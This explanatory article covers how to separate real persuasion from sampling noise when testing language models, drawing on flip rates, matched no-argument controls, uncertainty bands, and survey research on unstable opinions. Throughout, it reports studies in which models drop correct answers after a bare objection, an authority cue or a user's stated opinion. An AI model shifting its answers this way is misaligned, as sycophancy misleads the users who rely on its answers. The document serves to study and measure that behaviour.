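# Separating belief change from noise when measuring whether a language model was persuaded

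## What a persuasion test measures and why a changed answer is ambiguous

A persuasion test measures whether an argument changes a large language model's answer to a question. Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use these tests to learn how easily a user or another model can talk a model out of a correct answer, and sometimes whether good evidence can lead it to abandon a wrong one. They usually report the percentage of questions on which the answer changed. But answers also change when nobody has argued for anything, so that percentage combines the effect of the argument with several other effects.

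### The standard test

In a persuasion test, the experimenter asks the target model a question, records its answer, and then shows it an argument for a different answer. The persuader, who wrote the argument, may be a person, a second model, or the target model itself in an earlier session. The experimenter then asks the question again, usually in the same conversation, so that the first answer is still visible to the target. A final answer that differs from the first is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of eligible items on which the answer flips.

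Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, ran this test on 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They first instructed a model to write an argument, one to ten sentences long, for a wrong option. In a fresh session the target model answered the question on its own. If it was right, it then read the argument and answered again. Their flip rate is a conditional probability,

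$$\Pr(\text{final answer} \neq a^* \mid \text{first answer} = a^*,\ \text{an argument exists}),$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer; the last condition is there because models sometimes refused to write the argument. The rate ran from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Other studies use the same design with a different answer scale. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) treats a yes/no answer as the model's stated belief and a reversal as a belief shift. The model receives up to four persuasive messages and answers a separate yes/no question after each, because it can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) has one model argue for a claim in conversation with another, which rates its agreement from 1 to 5. The score is the change in agreement as a fraction of the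 change that was possible, so a move from 2 to 4 scores (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), about 0.67.

All of these designs attribute any difference between the answers before and after the argument to the argument itself, which would be valid if nothing else could change the answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) compared their own instrument with fourteen earlier ones. None of the fourteen included a rerun of the same transcript with only the user's objection deleted, though seven included something close to it. Huang, Kwak and An call one of their conditions a baseline, but it also consists of persuasive appeals (repetition, logic, credibility, emotion), so it can show how much a cleverer strategy adds but not how often the model would have changed its answer without persuasion.

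### Where a model's answer comes from

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. If the only options are "a" and "b", with logits of 2 and 1, the probability of "a" is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so at temperature 1 the model would answer "b" about one time in four. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top option approaches 100%. Researchers call the temperature-zero setting greedy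 decoding.

Temperature can also be used, separately from sampling, to calibrate a model's confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0 but used 3.3 in the formula for the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 12B model. They chose 3.3 because it brought the model's probabilities closest to how often it was right.

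Thousands of different free-text replies may amount to the same answer, so the practical way to estimate a model's distribution over answers is to ask many times and count. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 each multiple-choice question 50 times and asked each of six open models 100 times. A model's starting uncertainty is how evenly its answers split before it sees any argument, and this varied widely. Gemma 3 27B picked the same option every time on about 90% of questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B did so on only 20 to 30% in some subjects.

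### What "belief" and "persuasion" mean here

None of these studies depends on a claim about inner experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes philosophical theories on which believing something means having the right dispositions across many circumstances, and the narrower theories leave out conscious experience. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats belief as a matter of degree, taking from Bayesian epistemology the idea that a degree of belief is a probability that should match how often the event happens. For a persuasion test, then, a belief is a disposition to answer in a certain way, or a probability that appears in the model's answer or that a researcher computes from its outputs.

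Researchers can check whether one number can stand for all of a model's dispositions on a question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single hidden degree of belief from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the replies in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

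In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied small open models and found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, while the probability it assigned to its own answer often rose on the same turns. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that coherence grows with capability. So when a small model changes its answer, there may be no single underlying belief that changed.

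Persuasion needs a causal definition, because the point of the test is to find out what the argument did. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, define persuasiveness as the power of a text to alter the model's distribution over answers. In the simplest version of their score, for a question $q$, a text $c$ and a target answer $a$, this is

$$P(a \mid q, c) - P(a \mid q).$$

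This measure is better than a flip count because it compares two distributions instead of two draws, but it still counts too much as persuasion. In one of their experiments, the text simply asserts that the official language of Brazil is French, which gives the model no reason to change its answer. Persuasion in the stricter sense is the part of the shift that the argument's reasons cause. To isolate this content effect, we have to replace $P(a \mid q)$ with $P(a \mid q, c_0)$, where $c_0$ is a matched text that states the same conclusion without the reasons.

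### Six ways to get the same flip

Rome is about one degree of latitude further north than New York. In each of the invented exchanges below, a model is asked which city is further north, answers "New York" at first, and ends up choosing Rome. A test that only counts changed answers would record all of these exchanges identically.

Random sampling alone can change a model's answer. A user might send the same question twice and get "New York" the first time and "Rome" the second, perhaps because the model's probabilities for the two answers were 55% and 45% both times. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports three runs of the same persuasion judgments with different random seeds. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 89.8% of items, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so on 58.5%. The paper calls the variation negligible for seven of its eight models, including GPT-5.5. That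 seems fair for large effects, but less so when the effect under study is only a few points.

Wording and format can also change a model's answer. Suppose the user first asks for the name of a city, then writes "Is Rome further north than New York? Answer yes or no", and the model writes "Yes". The readout, meaning the format in which the experimenter collects the answer, has changed. The position of a formatting instruction matters too. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) moved a formatting instruction from the user's objection into the original question. On the same 36 items, Qwen2.5-3B then abandoned correct answers 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. When a second model grades the replies, the wording of its instructions can affect the result as well. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge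 model regraded 300 unchanged conversations under a reworded prompt and gave the same verdict as before on 92% of them.

Extra text alone may be enough to change a model's answer. For example, the user might paste in four paragraphs on houseplant care before asking again, and the model might then reply "Rome". The evidence on this cause is harder to interpret, because real texts have content as well as length. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that on some topics the share of shifted beliefs kept rising as models read more, while on progressive topics most shifts came early or not at all. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, length hardly mattered on average: one-sentence arguments flipped 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments flipped 50.2%. This could mean that one sentence of reasoning persuades nearly as well as ten, or that much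 of the flipping has little to do with the reasoning.

A user can also simply contradict the model. The user writes "I don't think that's right", and the model says "Sorry, it's Rome." Or the user writes "It's Rome", which also supplies a replacement answer. Tran tested the two separately and found that most of the effect came from the replacement. Among 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B kept when the question was repeated once, further repeats up to the fifth turn corrected two. Stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made answers less stable but didn't move them toward any particular answer.

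Models also differ in which of these moves them. Huang and Zhang tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on moral questions, each time subtracting the flips that occurred without the user's line. GPT-5-mini flipped 38.1 points more often when the user voiced the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer. The figures for Haiku were 13.1 and 21.7 points. In one of their transcripts, Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, as it had in all 21 preliminary trials. It changed its verdict to "wrong" after the user gave a contrary opinion in one line, without an argument. This kind of shift, toward a view because the user holds it and beyond what the evidence supports, is sycophancy.

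A model that changes its answer out of deference to a source leaves a similar record to one persuaded by an argument. For example, a user writes, "According to the verified source, the answer is Rome", and the model gives that answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) used a note of this form to endorse wrong answers to trivia questions. It flipped 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. When they kept the wrong answer fixed and varied only how authoritative the note sounded, the most hedged version flipped the fewest answers in every open model and the "verified" version flipped the most. Attribution also affects responses to full arguments. When Nikeghbal and colleagues added a note saying that the target model had written the argument in an earlier session, the average flip rate rose by 7.1 points, even though the reasoning was unchanged.

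The last possible cause of a changed answer is the reasons the user gives. The user writes "Rome is at 41.9 degrees north and New York at 40.7", and the model replies "Then it's Rome." The test is supposed to detect the effect of reasons, but the message also contradicts the model, points to an answer and adds text, so the changed answer alone doesn't show that the latitudes mattered. If the model still switched to Rome when the two numbers were swapped, the reasons had no effect.

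Some evidence suggests that models respond to the quality of an argument. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), successful rebuttals were, on average, better reasoned than the answers they displaced, while failed rebuttals were worse reasoned than the answers they challenged. But in the same study, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer 93.9% of the time when asked only "Are you sure?" *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, points out that a one-sided argument can persuade a model that is unable to evaluate it. Sometimes the model supplies its own reasons. When Huang and Zhang merely disagreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 about arithmetic problems, it wrote out new calculations in 70 to 91% of replies under most of their civil wordings, compared with 15% without the objection. Most of those replies ended up supporting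 the correct answer.

### Two opposite errors

A flip rate can be nearly the same for a model that an argument strongly affected and one that it didn't affect. Suppose model A answers "yes" to a yes/no question 60% of the time both before and after an argument, so the argument had no effect. Model B answers "yes" 95% of the time before the argument and 55% after it, which is a very large effect. If each answer is one independent draw, A flips 48% of the time and B flips 45.5% of the time. Under greedy decoding, neither model flips, because "yes" remains the more likely answer for both.

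Guo and colleagues show how a mistake related to calling model A gullible enters real sycophancy scores. After a model had chosen among four options, they suggested a fifth and counted how often it switched. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when its earlier answers had all agreed and 77.2% of the time when they had not. A pooled rate therefore depends on how many questions the model was unsure of to begin with, although these switches were not simply redraws from the old distribution, since the suggested option was new. Averaged over the seven models, pooled rates were only two to three points above the rates for questions answered with complete consistency, but the distortion grows when a mostly certain model is compared with a mostly uncertain one.

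The opposite error is to call model B stubborn. Nguyen and colleagues found cases in which a text made the answer it argued for much more probable without changing the model's top answer. Gupta and colleagues work through a milder case, in which a model that caves on 20% of sampled replies scores 0% under greedy decoding because holding firm is still its most likely reply. Kumaran and colleagues also found that advice agreeing with a model's first answer raised its confidence, which a count of changed answers does not measure.

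Developers who train against sycophancy need to know which of these they are measuring, since a model that learns never to change its answer will also ignore good corrections. So do people who set up debates between models and treat convergence as a sign that the better argument won. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* separated the sources of opinion shifts in such discussions and found that the largest was generally topic bias, a pull toward particular opinions on the topic whatever the other side says. The distinction also matters when a model grades essays or settles disputes between other systems, because a losing party may be able to reverse the verdict just by asking "Are you sure?", without offering an argument.

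## How often the answer changes when no argument is given

The simplest control for a persuasion test is to ask the question again without the argument. The share of items on which the answer changes is the baseline flip rate, and subtracting it from the flip rate after an argument should leave the flips that the argument caused. This only works if the model answers under the same conditions in the rerun as in the test. The baseline can be very different when the model answers again in the same conversation, with its earlier answer in the context, than when it answers in a fresh session with only the question.

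### Repeated answers in fresh sessions

Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the first with probability $p$ whenever someone asks. If two people ask it in separate sessions, their answers disagree when the first person gets option one and the second gets option two, or the other way round. Each of these has probability $p(1-p)$, so the repeat-disagreement rate is

$$d = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

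At $p = 0.9$ this comes to 18%. A model that gives the same answer nine times in ten will therefore seem to change its mind on almost one question in five, although nobody has tried to persuade it. The rate peaks at 50% for an even split and is about 2% at $p = 0.99$. With more than two options, it is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so a model that splits 80/10/10 over three options disagrees with itself 34% of the time. (A test that keeps only the items a model first answered correctly needs a different formula, because the selection favours lucky first draws.)

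The formula holds for one item at a time, and applying it to an average gives the wrong result. Imagine a test in which the model is certain on half of the items ($p = 1$) and evenly split on the other half ($p = 0.5$). The certain items never flip and the others flip half the time, so the true baseline is 25%. But the average $p$ is 0.75, and putting that into the formula gives 37.5%. In general,

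$$\bar d = 2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where the bars denote averages over items and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ between them. Here the variance is 0.0625, which accounts for the missing 12.5 points. The error can be much larger. If a model is certain that the answer is "yes" on half of a set of questions and certain that it is "no" on the rest, it says "yes" 50% of the time overall, and the formula would predict that half of its answers will flip. In fact none will.

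So we need to sample several answers to each question. If $k$ of $n$ samples give the minority answer, the best estimate of the question's repeat-disagreement rate is the share of all pairs of samples that disagree, $2k(n-k)/(n(n-1))$. If 21 samples split 19 to 2, 38 of the 210 pairs disagree, or 18.1%.

When all the samples agree, the estimated rate at which the answer changes is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each of their moral questions, and they point out that 21 matching answers are still compatible with a minority share of up to 13%. If the minority answer has probability $q$, the chance of never seeing it in 21 draws is $(1-q)^{21}$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.133, so larger values of $q$ would produce a unanimous sample less than 5% of the time. With a minority share of 13.3%, two fresh sessions would give different answers about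 23% of the time. The same calculation limits the minority share to 5.8% after 50 matching answers and 3.0% after 100. These limits apply to a single item, and most unanimous items probably have minority shares much closer to zero, but labeling them "certain" is justified only as a description of the sample.

### Low temperature and temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes this noise, but it also hides minority answers, which is why models A and B both showed no flips in the earlier example. If the model writes out its reasoning first, greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning, which may lead to a different answer from the one most sampled replies would reach.

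A low temperature above zero has a milder version of the same effect. For a one-token answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power. A split of 55 to 45 becomes roughly 88 to 12, and the repeat-disagreement rate drops from 49.5% to 21%, even though the model's logits are the same. A baseline flip rate therefore applies only to the model and settings it was measured with.

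Even at temperature zero, the same prompt doesn't always return the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to how servers group requests. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. UNC Charlotte lecture slides on the work explain that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it carries out the computation. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models are unpredictable in this way, whatever chip they run on. The lab also wrote replacement operations that give identical results for any batch size. Researchers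 can use these with open models on their own machines, but they can't control the batches on a commercial service.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only where two tokens are almost tied. The temperature-zero baseline is therefore small for most questions. It is still worth measuring, because these near-ties are also where an argument with only a slight effect would flip the answer.

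*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* reports three repeat runs at a low temperature of 0.1, in which eight models judged whether a reply on a debate forum would change the original poster's view. For a yes/no verdict, the average disagreement rate between two runs is two thirds of the share of items on which the three verdicts don't all match, because two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree on each of those items.

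| Model | Same verdict in all three runs | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 94.5% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.8% | 6.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81.5% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 58.5% | 27.7% |

For the eighth model, GPT-4o-mini, any two runs agreed on at least 94.2% of items. A low temperature therefore leaves a good deal of noise in some models, and a more capable model isn't always steadier. But these figures aren't no-argument baselines. The models read the same argument in every run, so the disagreement is noise in how they judged it. Without the argument, their answers might have varied more or less between runs.

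### When the first answer stays in view

The formula $2p(1-p)$ assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. In most persuasion tests it isn't, because the first answer is still in the transcript when the model answers again. The model therefore draws its second answer from a distribution conditioned on both the question and its first answer, rather than the question alone.

Kumaran and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt then gave it advice from a fictional second language model and said it could change its answer. The advice was either the same option as Gemma's first answer, the opposite option, or, in the neutral condition, just "xx". The prompt also stated the other model's accuracy, at one of six levels from 50% to 100%, and either showed Gemma its own first answer or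 replaced that with "xx" as well. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same option | close to 0% | 0% |
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% |
| Opposite option | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average of the three | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The figure of about 12% for hidden answers and neutral advice follows from the averages. Three times 32.5 is 97.5, and subtracting 85.0 leaves 12.5 points for the neutral and same-advice conditions together. The same-advice condition contributed almost none of this. Kumaran's group treats this cell as the experiment's baseline and describes it as a mixture of random sampling and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. As expected from such a mixture, Gemma gave a different answer less often when it had been more confident in its first one.

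When Gemma could see its first answer, however, it never changed it without opposing advice. A researcher who ran the usual test, with the first answer visible, but took the baseline from fresh sessions would subtract about 12 points from 39.2 and estimate the effect of the advice at 27 points. The matching baseline is zero, so the estimate should be the full 39.2. The two estimates differ more for GPT-4o. With neutral advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. Opposing advice changed 83.8% of its visible answers, so the estimated effect is 49 points with the hidden-answer baseline and 83 with the visible-answer baseline.

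Even when each effect is measured against the right baseline, comparing two effects can mislead if their baselines differ. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed 87.9% of GPT-4o's answers, about 53 points more than neutral advice did. With the answer shown, the difference was 83 points. The model followed opposing advice most of the time in both cases, and the difference was larger with the answer shown because neutral advice then changed far fewer answers. The larger difference therefore doesn't show that seeing its own answer made GPT-4o easier to persuade.

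Kumaran's group also tested whether the model keeps a visible answer simply because it copies what it sees. They gave it the trivial task of saying which of two numbers was even, and presented a wrong answer as its own. The model changed these planted answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own visible answers, so it wasn't simply copying. When they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model, seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. It departed from the first answer 33.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A model seems to stick with a visible answer mainly when it treats the answer as its own. In any test that plants a first answer in the transcript, the baseline may therefore depend on whose answer it appears to be.

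DeepSeek 7B, one of the weaker models in the study, changed its answer 33.7% of the time when the advice opposed that answer and 47.2% of the time when the advice agreed with it, so it wasn't following the advice. A test that included only opposing advice, with no control, would have made the model look moderately persuadable.

All these rates come from the 2025 preprint, which also compares the changes in confidence with Bayesian updating. A later version, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 and covers six models, adding Llama 70B and a much larger DeepSeek model.

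### Deleting only the user's line

A neutral-advice condition is a good but imperfect control, because it still mentions an adviser and an accuracy figure and shows the model an unexplained "xx". Huang and Zhang's instrument, SycoLens, uses a stricter control. Each test is a transcript with a question, a committed answer, and one line from the user, such as an opposing opinion or "Are you sure?". A fixed closing phrase then asks the model to settle the matter and state its answer. The matched control is the same transcript with only the user's line deleted. Both versions ask the model to answer again, so any effect of the request itself cancels out.

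They ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The questions came from two sets: 240 short moral vignettes, where the model says whether someone's action was wrong or acceptable, and a series of arithmetic problems with known answers. For a user line $\ell$ and a readout $F$, the effect is

$$\Delta_{\ell,F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat r_{i\ell F} - \hat r_{i,\text{control},F}\right).$$

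Here $\hat r_{i\ell F}$ is the share of replays of item $i$ with the user's line in which the final answer differs from the committed one, $\hat r_{i,\text{control},F}$ is the same share without the line, and $N$ is the number of items. If a model changes its answer to an item in 30% of replays with the line and 10% without it, the line's effect on that item is 20 percentage points. Because each item has several replays and its own control, the effects can be broken down by item, which a pooled flip rate doesn't allow.

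The control replays confirm what Kumaran's group found, on newer models and different questions. On the moral vignettes, every model changed its committed answer less often than independent redraws would predict. On the hardest arithmetic problems used for each model, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 0 to 1.1% of their answers, whereas independent redraws would have disagreed 27 to 41% of the time. Subtracting the redraw rate from the flip rate under pressure would give absurd results for these models, and could even make it look as if the user's objection had made them less likely to change their answers.

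Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less stable, changing as many as 26% of its answers to hard arithmetic problems when no one had objected. Its raw flip rate would therefore exaggerate how much a user can sway it. GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and Zhang added late and tested only on the moral vignettes, never changed its first committed answer in the control condition and changed only 2 of 24,000 such answers overall, both after "Are you sure?".

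The baseline also depends on which answer the model gave in that session. Suppose a model says "acceptable" in 80% of fresh sessions, but "wrong" this time. When Huang and Zhang replayed such minority answers followed by an opposing opinion, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer more often than in the control, by 32.5 to 76.8 points. Almost any comment from the user tended to send these models back to their usual answer, so most of these flips are not evidence of strong persuasion. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave up about 39% of their minority answers even when the user endorsed them. Replacing one majority answer with a differently worded majority answer made almost no difference.

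The length of the committed answer also matters. Huang and Zhang took items on which each model had given a minority answer of its own, planted minority-side answers of different lengths in the model's turn, and replayed them without an objection. Fresh draws would have returned to the majority answer 79% of the time. The models returned to it about 42% of the time after a planted one-line verdict, about 31% after a verdict with a rationale of normal length, and about 29% when the rationale was twice as long.

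The effect $\Delta$ can grow when the control rate falls, even if the user's line sways the model no more than before. In one arithmetic experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the committed answer was either a bare verdict ("smaller") or a verdict with the computed value. Adding the value raised the measured effect of the user's objection by 16 to 17 points. Under an opposing opinion, only 5.7 points of this came from a higher flip rate. The rest came from the control, where bare verdicts flipped 13.3% of the time and verdicts with a value flipped 2.4% of the time. The difference alone would exaggerate how much easier the value made the model to move, so a study should also report the control rate and the rate under pressure.

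A matched control also has to be run at the same time as the test replays, because providers can change a hosted model without notice. When Huang and Zhang re-sent the same prompts to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the result for one user line had fallen by 29 points, and they had to collect that part of the data again. In a later check across models, re-sending prompts after a month produced 2 clear differences in 41 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. The 29-point drop is still a good reason to take this precaution.

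### Items near an even split

With the baseline removed, we can ask whether an unsure model is easier to move or only noisier. Huang and Zhang score each item by how close the model's fresh answers come to an even split,

$$u = 1 - |2\hat p - 1|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the draws that give one of the two answers. The score is 0 when all 21 draws agree and 1 for an exactly even split. They count an item as near-even when $u$ is at least 0.35, which means that at least 4 of the 21 draws gave the minority answer.

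Averaged over ten models, the effect of an opposing opinion was 39.7 points larger on near-even items than on unanimous ones, and the effect of a mild objection ("I don't think your answer is right") was 36.5 points larger. The control is already subtracted, so sampling the answer again can't explain the difference. When a model has no settled view, one line from a user strongly influences what it says next. Claude Opus 5 was the exception and showed no effect at any level of uncertainty.

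This makes a model's overall score hard to interpret. An opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but that average combines 91.7 points on its ten near-even items with 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. The overall effect is a weighted average,

$$\Delta = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\Delta_b,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of items in each band of uncertainty and $\Delta_b$ is the effect within that band. As with the pooled switch rates described earlier, a different mix of questions would change the score. Using the same questions for every model doesn't solve the problem either, because the models were often unsure about different vignettes.

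Unanimous items still matter a lot because there are so many of them. They made up 175 to 223 of the 240 vignettes, depending on the model. In the three models that opposing opinions moved most, they contributed 53 to 61% of the total effect, so a test that left out every unsure item would still detect a lot of movement.

### Is a flip from certainty always sycophancy?

Guo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of comparison. Their method, MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation), summarises the spread of a model's repeated answers to a question as an entropy,

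$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\log_2 \hat p(a),$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of samples that chose option $a$. Entropy is 0 when every sample agrees, 0.47 bits for a split of 90 to 10 and 1 bit for an even split between two options. The fifth option that the experimenters suggest, after the model has chosen among four, is always wrong. The prompt says little more than "consider this alternative", and asks the model to choose between its original answer and the new one.

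In most cases, models switched answers more often when their entropy was above zero. The figures below are for questions on medical diagnosis and on business.

| Model | Diagnosis, $H=0$ | Diagnosis, $H>0$ | Business, $H=0$ | Business, $H>0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.9% | 67.2% | 40.4% | 61.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

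Guo's group calls the switches at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attributes them to the training that teaches models to please users. It calls the switches at higher entropy uncertainty-driven. Separating the two groups of questions is useful, but the evidence doesn't fully support the label "pure sycophancy".

Finite sample size is the smallest of the problems. A model that gives the same answer a hundred times could still give a different one up to 3% of the time, and with fifty identical answers the limit is almost 6%. That is far too little to explain Qwen's 48.9%, but it isn't negligible compared with Olmo's 4.9%.

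More importantly, a model can be consistent without having good grounds for its answer. It can give the same wrong answer a hundred times, and it should still change its mind if someone then shows it a proof. In a persuasion test with real arguments, many flips at zero entropy could therefore be desirable. MUSE avoids part of this difficulty because its basic prompt offers no reasons. But a new option is itself information, and someone who has picked the best of four answers may reasonably prefer a fifth that they hadn't considered. Guo's group found that models switched more readily to plausible suggestions than to implausible ones, even at zero entropy, so the models were responding to the content of the suggestion as well as to the fact that someone had made it.

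The way the options are chosen may add to this. The paper describes sampling answers to the full ten-option question, but it also plots entropies for the reduced sets of options, and it doesn't make clear which version the switch rates are based on. If it was the ten-option version, a model could always choose the same wrong answer, which might then be missing from the set of four. On questions where the model does this, the fifth option would be that answer one time in nine. A model that chose it would be returning to its own opinion, but MUSE would record the choice as pure sycophancy.

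MUSE is also one of the fourteen earlier instruments without a deleted-line control, and nothing in the procedure that Guo's group describes would serve as one. An added condition that asks the model to re-evaluate the four-option question without any suggestion would measure how often the request alone changes its answer. A second that offers all five options in a fresh session would measure how often the model picks the new option on its merits. The attribution to training is also untested because the experiment included only models that had already been through that training, as Guo's group acknowledges.

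SycoLens provides the better evidence that users can move a consistent model without giving reasons. It measured a 17.5-point effect on vignettes where Claude Sonnet 5's answers had been unanimous. The user offered no new option and no argument, and the control had already removed any flips that would have happened anyway.

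## How survey researchers separate opinion change from unstable answers

People also change their answers when nobody has argued with them, and survey researchers have disputed the reasons since the 1960s. Their problem is harder than the one with language models in one respect, because they can't erase a respondent's memory of the first interview before asking again. Some researchers tried to estimate how much of the change was real by interviewing the same people repeatedly. Others ran experiments with a comparison group to measure how much answers change without any persuasion.

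### Fixed opinions and random answers

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same American voters the same policy questions. Philip Converse, a political scientist there, published an analysis of their answers in 1964 and developed it further in 1970. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between answers two years apart, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

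Converse doubted that so many people had really changed their minds. The overall division of opinion had barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. People's 1960 answers also correlated about as strongly with their 1956 answers as with their 1958 answers. If lasting changes of mind had reduced the correlation to 0.4 over two years, it should have fallen to about 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, over four.

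He proposed a "black and white" model instead. Some people have a fixed opinion and give it every time, and everyone else picks an answer at random at each interview. Suppose there are two equally likely answers and a share $s$ of people have fixed opinions. The share who give the same answer twice is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

If 65% of people repeat their answer, as in Converse's 13 out of 20, then $s$, the share who have an opinion, is 30%, and the other 70% are guessing. A quarter of the guessers would give the same answer three times in a row by chance, so a consistent record doesn't prove that someone has an opinion.

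The model implies that anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so these people's answers from 1958 and 1960 should be uncorrelated. Those who didn't change sides include both people with real opinions and guessers who happened to pick the same side twice, so their answers should correlate, but not perfectly. Converse first tested this on the question he thought most likely to fit the model, which was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. The model predicted correlations of 0 and 0.47 for the two groups, and the observed correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. He concluded that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. Other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small third group of people who had genuinely changed their minds. He called the random answers "non-attitudes".

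### The Metallic Metals Act

People can answer questions on which they have no opinion. In the best-known example, the market researcher Sam Gill reported in the magazine *Tide* in 1947 that 70% of respondents had expressed an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. Their options included saying that it would be a good move for the United States or that it should be left to the individual states.

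The 70% figure is poor evidence, though it still circulates. Gill's article gave no sample size and didn't describe the respondents or how hard the interviewers pressed them for an answer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for documentation of the survey in 1981, found none, and concluded that it was better treated as an anecdote. Their own research confirmed that people give opinions on things they know nothing about, though less often than Gill's figure suggests. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati estimated that 20 to 40% of Americans will do so.

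The number of people who answer without having an opinion depends partly on whether the question offers "don't know" as an option. In a 1978 experiment that Smith describes, respondents placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question didn't mention "don't know", 4.7% gave that answer, compared with 22.4% when it did. Many people who would have said they had no position therefore gave one when "don't know" wasn't offered. If one of them then reads an argument and gives a different answer, the researcher may record a change of opinion even though the person had no opinion to begin with.

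### Vague questions and the three-wave method

*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) argues that most people have stable views but express them differently from one interview to the next because the questions and response categories are vague. Achen estimated the size of this measurement error in Converse's data and found that it explained nearly all of the inconsistency. He also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a large group of people who were purely guessing.

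Converse replied that the team behind these questions had written others that people answered consistently, and that political elites gave coherent answers even to the simple ones. Smith thinks the point about elites is weak for the United States, because Converse had not interviewed American elites repeatedly and the questions he asked candidates for Congress often differed notably from the originals. Achen noted that Converse had revised them because the originals were too simplistic for politicians to answer easily.

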